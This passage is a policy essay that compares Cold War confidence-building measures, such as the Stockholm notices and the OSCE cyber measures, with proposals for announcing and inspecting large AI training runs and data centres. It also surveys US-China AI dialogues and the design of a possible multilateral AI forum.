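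The CSCE also worked by consensus and still agreed to compulsory inspections, so the consensus rule alone cannot explain why neither forum has them. One difference is that Europe had two main sides, each with something to trade. Asia has several separate rivalries, and a concession that reassures India about Pakistan does little for Japan or Vietnam. The members also dispute territory, and governments that disagree about who owns Kashmir or the South China Sea would have to decide whose permission an inspector needed there. Taiwan, whose status is the most dangerous of these disputes, belongs to neither forum.

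### The OSCE's cyber measures

The OSCE's members adopted 11 measures on cyber security in December 2013 and five more on 10 March 2016. Russia seized Crimea between the two dates, and ambassadors at the 2016 meeting also argued about its aggression against Ukraine. According to the OSCE's *1092nd Plenary Meeting of the Council* (2016), Russia's delegation said the agreement showed that consensus was possible "regardless of the political situation" and stressed that the measures were voluntary.

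The table gives the main measures and what governments have done about them, based on Pleil's study.

| Measure | What states agreed to do | Practice by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| National views, 2013 | Describe cyber threats, in as much detail as they choose | Some states do so regularly |
| Consultations, 2013 | Talk after an incident to avoid misunderstandings | Exercises in 2024 and 2025, but no real case |
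| Contact points, 2013 | Name officials whom others can reach | All but one state, up from about 60 per cent in 2015 |
| Terminology, 2013 | Share national definitions and try to agree on common ones | A glossary of over 2,000 terms, with no plan for common definitions |
| Protected channels, 2016 | Help officials use secure communications | Most states connected, with nine standard message forms |

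Governments have used the contacts. Kazakhstan asked another state for information during an incident, and the Czech Republic warned others about attacks on hospitals during the pandemic. The secretariat tests the network twice a year, sometimes giving officials 24 hours to confirm that they can be reached. However, the OSCE's project page, *Strengthening the Work of the Confidence-Building Measure 8 Point of Contact*, says the network still has "significant untapped potential".

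Pleil calls the consultation measure widely implemented because states have practised it together. That description is generous, since the measure is meant for crises and nobody has used it in one, although there have been occasions to do so. In June 2017, for example, 15 months after Russia accepted the second set of measures, destructive software called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian tax program to 65 countries. It caused damage estimated at more than $10 billion, and Western governments attributed it to Russian military intelligence.

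### Why cyber inspectors have nothing to count

None of the 16 measures contains a threshold or an inspection. Stockholm's negotiators could bargain over troop numbers because both sides agreed on what counted as a soldier. Governments have no agreed definition of a cyber weapon, and a program can be copied in seconds. Pleil points out that defenders use the same tools as attackers to look for weak spots in a network. Some attackers use almost no software of their own and rely on the administrative programs already on their victim's computers.

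Budgets reveal little for the same reason, though recruitment and contracts with companies that sell attack tools might show a trend. Companies own much of the relevant infrastructure, and governments sometimes hire outsiders to carry out operations, so an inspection of military offices could miss both.

Inspection could also reduce the value of cyber weapons. An unknown software flaw loses most of its military value once a rival learns of it and repairs its own systems, whereas a tank is just as useful after a foreign officer has seen it. Inspectors might also discover weaknesses in the host's network. But states accept intrusive visits to nuclear sites, as Pleil notes, so secrecy need not rule out inspection altogether. She attributes the lack of cyber verification to a shortage of practical methods and political will.

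### Conditions for inspection

Five conditions help explain the different results.

| Case | Activity outsiders can see | Agreed map | Rough parity | Shared fear of war | Stronger side accepts scrutiny | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe on land, from 1986 | Yes | Largely | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| China, Russia and Central Asia | Yes | Largely | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| China and India | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Only in part | No |
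| United States and China at sea | Partly | No | Not at first | Partly | No | No |
| Asia-wide forums | Yes | No | No | Varies | No | No |
| OSCE cyber measures | Rarely | Borders matter less | Hard to measure | Partly | No | No |

The judgements in the table are rough, and several conditions tend to be missing together, so six cases are too few to tell which matters most. Two comparisons are more useful. China signed border agreements with India and with its northern neighbours in the same year, and the clearest difference was whether the governments agreed on the border. The OSCE's members accepted inspectors for armies but not for cyber operations. The membership and the consensus rule were the same in both cases, so they cannot explain the difference, and the nature of the activity is a better explanation.

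The importance of shared fear is harder to test. Kosaka (2026), in *From Confidence-Building Measures to Arms Control and Disarmament in the Helsinki Process*, argues that the CSCE survived the Polish crisis partly because all its members wanted to reduce the risk of war, even as they quarrelled over human rights. Beijing and Washington also want to avoid an accidental war, so they have a reason to keep the maritime talks. But China uses exercises around Taiwan to pressure the island's government, and announcing them in advance could add to that pressure.

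The best evidence of whether the stronger side will accept such measures comes from Stockholm, where the United States, which had the stronger navy, kept independent naval exercises exempt. Ships at sea are not much harder to see than the tanks that the same governments opened to inspectors, so difficulty of observation probably doesn't explain the exemption.

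## Could large AI training runs be announced and inspected as exercises were?

A large training run needs a building full of chips that draws as much power as a town, so inspectors would have something to count, unlike with cyber weapons. Governments could in principle announce such runs as they once announced military exercises.

A few researchers have suggested something like this. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop that OpenAI and a Berkeley laboratory held in 2023. The participants recalled the practice of inviting observers to exercises, but they proposed milder measures, such as hotlines and published descriptions of finished models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes further. It comes from the Machine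 Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans, and it sketches a path to a treaty led by the United States and China. At an early stage, the two governments would tell each other in advance about major training runs and releases above agreed sizes.

### The Stockholm rules applied to chips

The table translates the main rules of 1986. The figures for AI are only illustrations.

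| Stockholm rule | What governments would count | Who would report | What a rival could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (13,000 troops) | Arithmetic operations in all the training of one model, for example 10²⁶ | The company, to its own government | An upper limit, from the number of chips and the days they run |
| Notice (42 days) | Days before the main run starts | The government where the data centre stands, to all the others | Whether power use at the site changes on the announced date |
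| Contents of the notice | Developer, purpose, site, dates, number and type of chips, expected operations | The same government, using the company's figures | The site and the chips, but hardly the purpose |
| Annual calendar | Runs planned for the coming year | Each government, after asking its companies | Whether later notices match it |
| Observation | Nothing: visitors would get briefings and perhaps test the finished model | The host government and the company | Only what the hosts show them |
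| Inspection (three a year) | Chips, power and computer logs at a site the rival names | The inspecting government, to all the others | Whether the site could have done more than the notice describes |
| Limit on unannounced activity (40,000 troops) | Runs above a higher figure, for example 10²⁷, that are missing from the calendar | Each government | Very little, unless it can find hidden sites |

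The host state would have to announce a training run, as it did a military exercise under the Stockholm measures. American companies also build data centres abroad, so foreign governments would have to announce any large runs those companies carried out there.

A calendar of the largest training runs would be short. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that only a few companies could carry out such runs, and only once or twice a year. Companies now release models more often than that, but even a calendar with several dozen entries would be no longer than Europe's for 1987, which had 47.

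Observation is the hardest measure to adapt to AI. Officers watching an exercise could see which way the tanks were heading, but a data center looks the same whether its computers are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

### How large is a large run?

Regulators measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that the chips perform. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow a company to estimate the total by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieve.

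Suppose a company uses 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100. They run for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

100,000 × 7,776,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is three times California's legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations and 31 times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. The chips perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations a day, so the run passes the European threshold on the third day and California's on the 29th.

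A rival might be able to estimate the number of chips and the length of the run from outside, but not the 40 per cent. At 30 per cent the total would be 2.3 × 10²⁶, and at 50 per cent 3.9 × 10²⁶. Both are well above 10²⁶, so the uncertainty would matter only for runs closer to a threshold. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent, so a company whose run used 1.2 × 10²⁵ could in good faith estimate 9.5 × 10²⁴ and send no notice.

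### Reporting rules at the end of 2026

The EU's rule is the closest to a Stockholm notice. A developer that puts a model on the European market must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its training will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. The guidelines ask companies to estimate the total before the main run begins, so they may have to send the notice before training starts. The notice contains the estimate to two significant figures and the method used, but need not give the site or the dates. The Commission does not have to share the notice with other governments, though the Act requires it to publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 52*).

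The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). These powers are stronger than any Stockholm inspector had, but the evaluation unit had only 36 staff that summer (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The EU's AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

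California's law, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later training. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework, publish a report on each new model when they release it, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. New York amended its law in March 2026 to match California's, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement every two years, and the state's financial regulator may consider further reporting duties, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Neither state requires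 a company to announce a training run before it starts.

The federal government also looks mainly at finished models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for some weeks. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

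The US government once planned a reporting rule much closer to the Stockholm calendar. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that companies file quarterly reports on any training run above that size that they planned to carry out within six months. Companies would also have reported any cluster of chips with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations a second, which is exactly the peak speed of the 100,000 chips in the example. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finalized the rule.

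### When the notices would fall due

Suppose the run in the example starts on 1 March 2027 and the company releases the model on 1 September.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 15 November 2026 | Last day for a Stockholm-style calendar of the runs planned for 2027 |
| 15 January 2027 | The company's quarterly report would mention it, under the abandoned American plan |
| 18 January | Last day for a Stockholm-style notice, 42 days ahead |
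| 1 March | The run starts |
| 3 March | It passes 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 14 March | Last day for the EU notice, if the company finished its estimate on the eve of the run |
| 29 March | The run passes 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 30 May | The run ends |
| 2 August | Earliest access for the American government under the voluntary framework |
| 1 September | Release, with public reports under the Californian and New York laws |

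The public in California and New York would get its report three months after training ended. Even the EU notice could arrive up to two weeks after training began.

A company could also try to stay under a threshold by dividing a training run into stages. It might first train the model on general text, then on code and mathematics, then on practice tasks with answers a computer can check, and finally on examples of good conduct. If each stage took 22.5 days, each would use about 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below a threshold of 10²⁶. Armies could stay under a threshold in a similar way, by splitting one exercise between several commanders.

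The European and Californian rules close this loophole by adding the stages together. The European Commission treats everything a company does to a model after the first large run as work on the same model. If another company takes over the model, it takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one, is harder to deal with. The EU leaves out the compute used to train the large model. It counts the compute used to generate unpublished training material with that model, including discarded drafts, but this may be a small part of the total. A company could train a very large model, keep it in-house, and sell a small one that never reaches the threshold. An international rule would have to cover the large model even if the company never sold it.

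### What could a rival verify?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that each state's nuclear declarations are both correct and complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) applies the same two tests to AI.

Checking that declarations are complete means looking for undeclared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that a site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. A program that searches satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit into a shipping container.

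The cluster in the example is ten times larger than the smallest that satellites reliably find, so hiding it would be difficult, though Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule it out. Ownership records provide a separate check. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the others, which would leave around a million unaccounted for, still enough for ten clusters of 100,000 chips.

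Inspectors could count chips and read electricity meters at a declared site today if the host let them in. The meters would show that the chips were busy, but not what they were doing. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that a state could blur the difference between training a model and running one for customers, or split one training run across several small sites. Limiting the speed of the cables between chips would help, because training currently needs much faster links than serving customers does. They think such a limit is possible with existing technology but has many drawbacks, and it could stop working if training methods change.

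Company records would add detail. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies use their logs and bills to report twice a year to the American government on how much compute each customer has used. The companies would need to pool this information, since a customer could split a run between providers. A foreign government would find such records less convincing, because the companies it suspects would have written them.

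Other proposals try to get around this problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes recording the data that passes between a cluster and the outside world, as evidence for later checks on what the chips were doing. Chips could also measure their own use, or produce a mathematical proof that a company trained a model as it said. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that these tools do not yet exist in a form governments could rely on. Scher and Abecassis's team cites an estimate of two to five years for secure chip-level monitoring, and knew of no significant progress by 2025. Baker and colleagues add that existing mathematical proofs of training do not hide a model's design, which developers guard closely.

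A rival could therefore check today that a large site exists, how many chips it holds and how heavily they are used. It could not check what the chips are computing without seeing things the host wants to keep secret. Inspectors under the 1986 Stockholm agreement had an easier job because they could count tanks from the outside.

### Treaty drafts with FLOP limits

Most proposals for an AI treaty would use compute thresholds to forbid training runs rather than to require notice of them. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set limits: the draft by Scher and colleagues, the plan for a global "pause button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. The last column shows how soon the chips in the example would reach each limit.

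| Draft | Licence or monitoring above | Ban above | Time to reach the ban |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 7 hours |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None given | 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 289 days |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 289 days |

The strictest draft treaty shows how much more a ban requires than a notice does. Before any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a government would have to provide an estimate of the run's size and give an international body access to all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, every government would have to register each cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Finding all of these clusters would be very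 hard, because a hundred fit in a container.

A system of notices can tolerate some gaps, whereas a single hidden run could defeat a ban. The system could therefore start with a high threshold and cover only sites that are hard to hide.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Notice of a military exercise reassured neighbouring states because it gave a harmless explanation for troop movements that could look like preparations for an attack. Notice of a training run may do the opposite. If the US government fears that China is about to build a much stronger model, a notice that a Chinese company will start training one in six weeks confirms that fear. American companies might respond by starting their own runs sooner.

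A precedent for announcing training runs is the 1988 agreement in which Washington and Moscow promised each other at least 24 hours' notice of every long-range ballistic missile launch, because a test can look like the start of an attack. Notices of training runs would be useful for a different reason. A government that trusts it will hear about every very large run has less reason to fear a secret one and race against it. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint makes sense only if each side is confident that the other is restrained too. A notice would provide little of this confidence unless inspectors could check it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) similarly finds that single American measures to reassure rivals would probably be inadequate, but that several together might work.

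A notice would also reveal commercial secrets, because the size and timing of a run indicate a company's budget and when to expect its next model. Governments could keep the notices confidential, as China and its neighbours do with their border troop figures, and give only a range for the number of computing operations. But a rival government would still receive the notices and might pass them to its own companies.

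Compute is also becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the training compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 10²⁵ in two years. Companies can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when people use it, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold imposes duties based on this. Troop numbers were a steadier measure, since a force of 13,000 soldiers changed little between 1986 and 1990.

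Governments could revise the threshold, but they face pressure both to raise it and to lower it. As chips get cheaper, more models pass a fixed threshold, and regulators have more notifications to read. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which dates from 2023, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. Better training methods are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let developers build equally capable models with less compute. A forum could avoid some of this pressure by asking each government to announce its companies' ten largest runs of the year, whatever their size. Rivals would learn more about who is making the greatest effort than about which runs are dangerous, but the Stockholm thresholds did not measure danger either.

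Soldiers go home after an exercise, but a training run leaves the company with a file that it can copy and run in many places. A thief or another government can copy the file too. A notice of the training run does not show how many copies will be running six months later.

Finally, companies do the training. Soviet generals had to obey once Gorbachev overruled them, but an American president would need a law or the companies' consent to collect plans for future runs. Under the abandoned 2024 rule, Washington would have collected those plans. Sharing them with Beijing would be far more controversial, and the companies could fairly object that their competitors would benefit.

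### Announcing data centres, internal use or releases

Some of these problems would shrink if governments announced something other than training runs.

Releases are the easiest to check, because everyone can see them. Notice of a release would give other governments time to prepare, for example by fixing software that the new model might be able to attack. But it would come too late to ease the fear of secret models. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones.

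Governments could instead announce when a company starts using a new model internally, for instance to do AI research. This is closer to what rivals fear, and some domestic laws already cover it. California's law addresses the risks of internal use, and *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies that models they never release may still fall under the EU's AI Act. But internal use is the hardest of all for a foreign government to verify, because nothing visible happens when a company's staff switch to a better model.

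Data centres are slow to build and visible from space. Declaring them would resemble the Vienna Document's yearly exchange of data on forces. The declarations would reveal little about anyone's plans, but they would give governments the baseline they need to recognise unusual jumps in compute use, which Wagman suggests treating as an agreed warning sign.

Declared sites would also make notices of training runs easier to check. In 90 days, 100,000 chips can perform at most about 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations. A rival that knew the number of chips at each site could therefore calculate the largest run that might have gone unannounced. Its inspectors would need to see the chips and the electricity meters, but not the code. Governments could begin these inspections with today's technology at sites of 100,000 chips or more, and add smaller sites once they can find them.

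## What would a standing forum on AI look like, and what exists already?

Governments that agreed to declare their data centres to each other would need somewhere to negotiate the rules and to complain when a declaration looked wrong. By the end of 2026, governments had many forums for discussing AI, but none had all the features that had made the CSCE an institution by 1990.

### The American-Chinese dialogue

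American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed under President Biden. Two years later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Beijing to resume the talks, as Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). By mid-September they had signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026).

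The new dialogue began that month as part of the two countries' trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at a bank's offices in New York, and the Americans proposed that each government notify the other of security incidents involving AI. When Xi visited Washington a few days later, the two sides agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and on a channel for incidents, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House calls the forum the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term for AI, and Beijing calls it the AI Dialogue.

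Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not mention this. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel, what counted as an incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They had promised another exchange in November but had not announced a separate date for it.

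Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent went further, saying they had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Biden and Xi had said the same about nuclear weapons in 2024. These pledges resemble the declarations that the Warsaw Pact wanted at Stockholm in that they cannot be verified, since no inspector could tell whether a person or a program had approved a strike. They may still help an officer in either army who wants to argue against automating a decision.

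Holding the AI dialogue within trade talks helps because trade officials meet often and both governments want something from those talks. But a dispute over tariffs could stop the AI dialogue, much as the dispute over Taiwan stopped the maritime talks in 2022. The early evidence is mildly encouraging, since the Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after the United States tightened its limits on chip sales to China.

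### Bodies with more members

| Body | Who takes part | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits, since 2023 | Dozens of governments, and companies | Issue declarations and collect voluntary pledges | Check whether anyone keeps them |
| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel | All UN members; the panel has 40 experts | Hold a yearly discussion and publish scientific assessments | Deal with military AI, or impose duties |
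| World AI Cooperation Organisation, proposed by China | Governments that choose to join | Co-ordinate national rules, if members agree | Bind governments outside it |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | Promise outside testing and shared alerts | Speak for the United States or China |

The first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, was the most promising of these. The United States and China both signed its declaration on the risks of advanced AI. Later hosts in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi widened the agenda. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final text in Paris. The series has no permanent office, so its direction depends heavily on each host. Switzerland is due to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

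The UN General Assembly created its dialogue and panel in August 2025, and scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026. The agenda was still quite open in January 2026, when the NYU Center on International Cooperation proposed a sequence of tasks for the dialogue in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026). The United States voted against the panel's membership in February. Even so, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) found that the UN forum was advancing. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework within a year, according to Al Jazeera.

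China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI organisation in Shanghai in July 2025. *Global cooperation key to regulating AI* (Dzodin, 2025), a supportive article in a Chinese state newspaper, reports his warning that a few countries and companies might otherwise keep the technology to themselves. Digital Watch's *China pushes global leadership on AI governance* describes the plan as an attempt to fill a gap left by fragmented national rules. Li's warning is likely to appeal to governments that cannot build advanced models themselves, but American officials would be very unlikely to join a body that Beijing had designed. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), White House officials had indicated that they would reject worldwide governance of AI even before OpenAI suggested a global body including the United States and China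 in May 2026.

France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and seven other companies, but Google, Meta and the two leading AI powers did not. According to The Next Web, the call sets no deadlines, and its signatories promise outside testing only "where appropriate".

### Earlier proposals

Researchers were recommending confidence-building measures for AI well before governments took them up. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) considered them for military AI, and the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, later studied how states might agree on them multilaterally. The workshop that OpenAI and a Berkeley laboratory held in 2023 produced a list for large general-purpose models. It included setting up hotlines, publishing descriptions of models, sharing incident reports, rehearsing crises in tabletop exercises, marking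 AI-made content, jointly attacking each other's models to find weaknesses, and exchanging test results and datasets.

The most developed plan for a standing body comes from Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. They would model it on the maritime safety talks that the United States and China have held since 1998. A co-ordinating group would oversee smaller groups of technical officials, cyber specialists and company representatives. The smaller groups would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set procedures for alerts, and review incidents. Godek and Elmgren argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find the talks useful.

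In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) suggests judging the dialogue and alert channel that the two governments have agreed on as voluntary measures that make accidents and misunderstandings less likely. She points out that they have no enforcement or verification, and would neither restrain AI development nor change the balance between the two countries, so they are not arms control.

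These plans borrow from the American-Soviet hotlines or the maritime talks, which involved two countries and one subject, and none takes the CSCE as its model. The OSCE does some work on AI. Its parliamentary assembly has a special representative on the subject, the Italian politician Federica Onori, according to Decode39's *OSCE pushes for balanced AI governance*. Switzerland, which chaired the organisation in 2026, held a conference in Geneva on anticipating new technologies, as van Kooten noted in *The Regulatory Challenge of AI* (2026). But China does not belong to the OSCE, and the organisation may not have a chair in January. The design of a CSCE for AI therefore has to be inferred largely from the European record.

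### Two members, a dozen or everyone?

The argument for limiting the forum to the United States and China is that they build the most advanced models and already have a channel, while each additional government could leak information or veto decisions. A third country could also do little to stop an accident between them. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the two have to lay the foundation for everyone else, although some precautions, such as better security at biological laboratories, would have to be worldwide.

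Two governments can also cancel a meeting without offending anyone else, and they have no third party to draft a compromise. Neither controls everything AI depends on. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, a Dutch company makes machines needed to produce them, and American companies are building data centres in the Gulf. Linking 12 governments by separate alert lines would take 66 lines, while a common network would need one set of rules.

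Admitting every country would give the forum more legitimacy, since an AI accident could harm people anywhere. It would also bring the UN's disputes into the forum, and American opposition to UN bodies on AI makes a forum open to all countries unlikely for now.

A better start would be to keep the bilateral channel and build a forum of perhaps 12 to 20 members around it, including the main chip producers, the countries with the largest data centres and a few governments that both rivals trust. Whether to include Russia is a difficult question. It has comparatively little AI computing power and a long record of blocking OSCE decisions, but Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) describes an agreement among the three leaders on nuclear risks. The United States and China might therefore want Russia present when the forum discusses AI in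 nuclear command.

Taiwan's participation raises a problem like that of the two Germanies in 1972. China would not join a forum that admitted Taiwan as a state, but both belong to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation group, which calls its members "economies" and lists Taiwan as Chinese Taipei. An AI forum could use the same arrangement, at least for its work on chips and data centres.

### A seat for companies

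A forum on AI would have more reason to include companies than the CSCE, whose delegates could negotiate about tanks without inviting tank manufacturers. AI companies plan the training runs, operate many of the data centres and are usually the first to know when a model has done something dangerous. Carnegie recommends using their expertise while keeping the companies' own interests in mind, and Godek and Elmgren would put them in the working groups. Companies also attended the summer's AI conferences and signed the Paris Call.

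However, a company with a full seat could block rules that would cost it money, and governments might find it convenient to blame companies for broken promises. The two sides' companies would also not be equally independent, because an American executive can criticise Washington in front of foreign delegates much more safely than a Chinese executive can criticise Beijing.

As a compromise, each government could answer for every data centre on its territory, as with notices of training runs. Companies would attend technical meetings and supply the figures, but would have no vote or veto. Funding also raises the question of companies' influence. SCSP, an American think tank, proposes an international AI body funded mostly by governments, in proportion to their voting shares. Companies would pay a smaller part, according to their market value. SCSP worries that too much private money would make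 people suspect corporate capture, which is a sound reason to keep the companies' share small.

### What could fill the baskets?

The table is a guess at what governments might trade over AI in a package like the Final Act.

| Basket | What Washington might want | What Beijing might want | What others might want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Prompt warnings, and counts of chips at large Chinese sites | Prompt warnings, and limits on military AI | Warnings about accidents that could reach them |
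| Trade and chips | Reliable supplies of rare earths | Predictable access to advanced chips | Chips and computing power at fair prices |
| People and access | Contacts with Chinese safety researchers | Visas for scientists, and recognition of poorer countries' claims | Affordable models, and training for their own specialists |

The obvious exchange would be to let China buy better chips if it declared the sites that housed them and let inspectors count them. Many American officials would object that chips are the source of the American lead, and that an inspector cannot take them back. The offer may also appeal less to China than it seems. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips it may buy, because it is building its own supply. If he is right, only newer chips would tempt Beijing, which Washington is least willing to sell.

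Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* opposes such bargaining at the start. It recommends regular meetings where technical experts share research and methods without concessions in return, and it postpones red lines until the two sides have built a minimum of trust. This would be easier to begin, and nobody would hold up an alert system to get better terms on tariffs. But a forum with nothing to trade may never get beyond exchanging information, as the Asian forums show. It would be sensible to agree on warnings first, without conditions, and keep the bargaining for inspections, which require the host to give something up.

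### Human rights and Chinese participation

A third basket on rights is the hardest part of Helsinki to copy. Supporters of including one could argue that AI helps governments watch and censor their citizens, that Western parliaments would not accept a forum that ignored this, and that the Helsinki clauses on rights had a lasting influence.

China would probably stay out of an AI forum that reviewed its treatment of dissidents. Its leaders know what happened to the Soviet Union, and they want nothing from an AI forum as much as Brezhnev wanted the Helsinki summit. Without China, Western governments would have a stronger text but could not inspect Chinese data centres.

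General questions of human rights would therefore be better left to other bodies. The forum could still agree on practical matters directly connected to safety, such as visas for researchers, publication of safety tests, and protection for employees who report an accident. Protecting these employees would do part of what the citizens' groups of the 1970s did. The protection would be uneven, since an engineer in California can turn to journalists, courts and members of Congress, while an engineer in Hangzhou has far less protection. Western governments would be making a real concession by accepting this, and their critics would point that out.

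### Who could broker?

Switzerland has a tradition of hosting talks and will host the next AI summit. Singapore has close ties with both the United States and China. Gulf governments have money and data centres, but China might doubt their neutrality because they depend on American chips. India would bring influence as a host, but its border dispute with China would make it an awkward mediator.

Scientists could help with definitions. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes unofficial dialogues between leading Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. Other unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts have covered loss of control over AI, cyber attacks, biological risks and the meaning of terms, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Participants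 in these meetings can draft text that neither government has to endorse at first, but they cannot commit anyone to it.

Some officials would prefer no go-between, because a third country might learn secrets or pursue its own interests. Europe's neutral states were useful go-betweens even though they had interests of their own. But even good go-betweens would not make an AI forum work if the United States or China did not want one.

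### Decisions, staff and meetings

SCSP's voting shares would give more weight to countries that matter more to AI, and would stop a small state from delaying everyone. Yet no formula is likely to satisfy both the United States and China unless each can block decisions it dislikes. Deciding by consensus is simpler and gives members a reason to carry out what they have accepted.

The forum would need protection against a single member blocking decisions, as Malta did in the Helsinki process and Russia has in the OSCE. Members could limit the veto to new duties, to avoid the OSCE's paralysis. They could also let a smaller group adopt a measure among themselves if the others declined to join. This would not work for measures that need both rivals, but it would take away most of a small state's power to block agreement until its demands are met.

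The CSCE managed for 15 years without a permanent staff, and an American government hostile to global bodies might accept a forum more readily if it had none. But an alert network needs somebody to keep the contact list, test the network and store declarations securely. A technical office of 20 or 30 people on loan from members could do this. The office would be an attractive target for spies, so governments might have to send the most sensitive figures directly to each other, with the office recording only that they had been sent.

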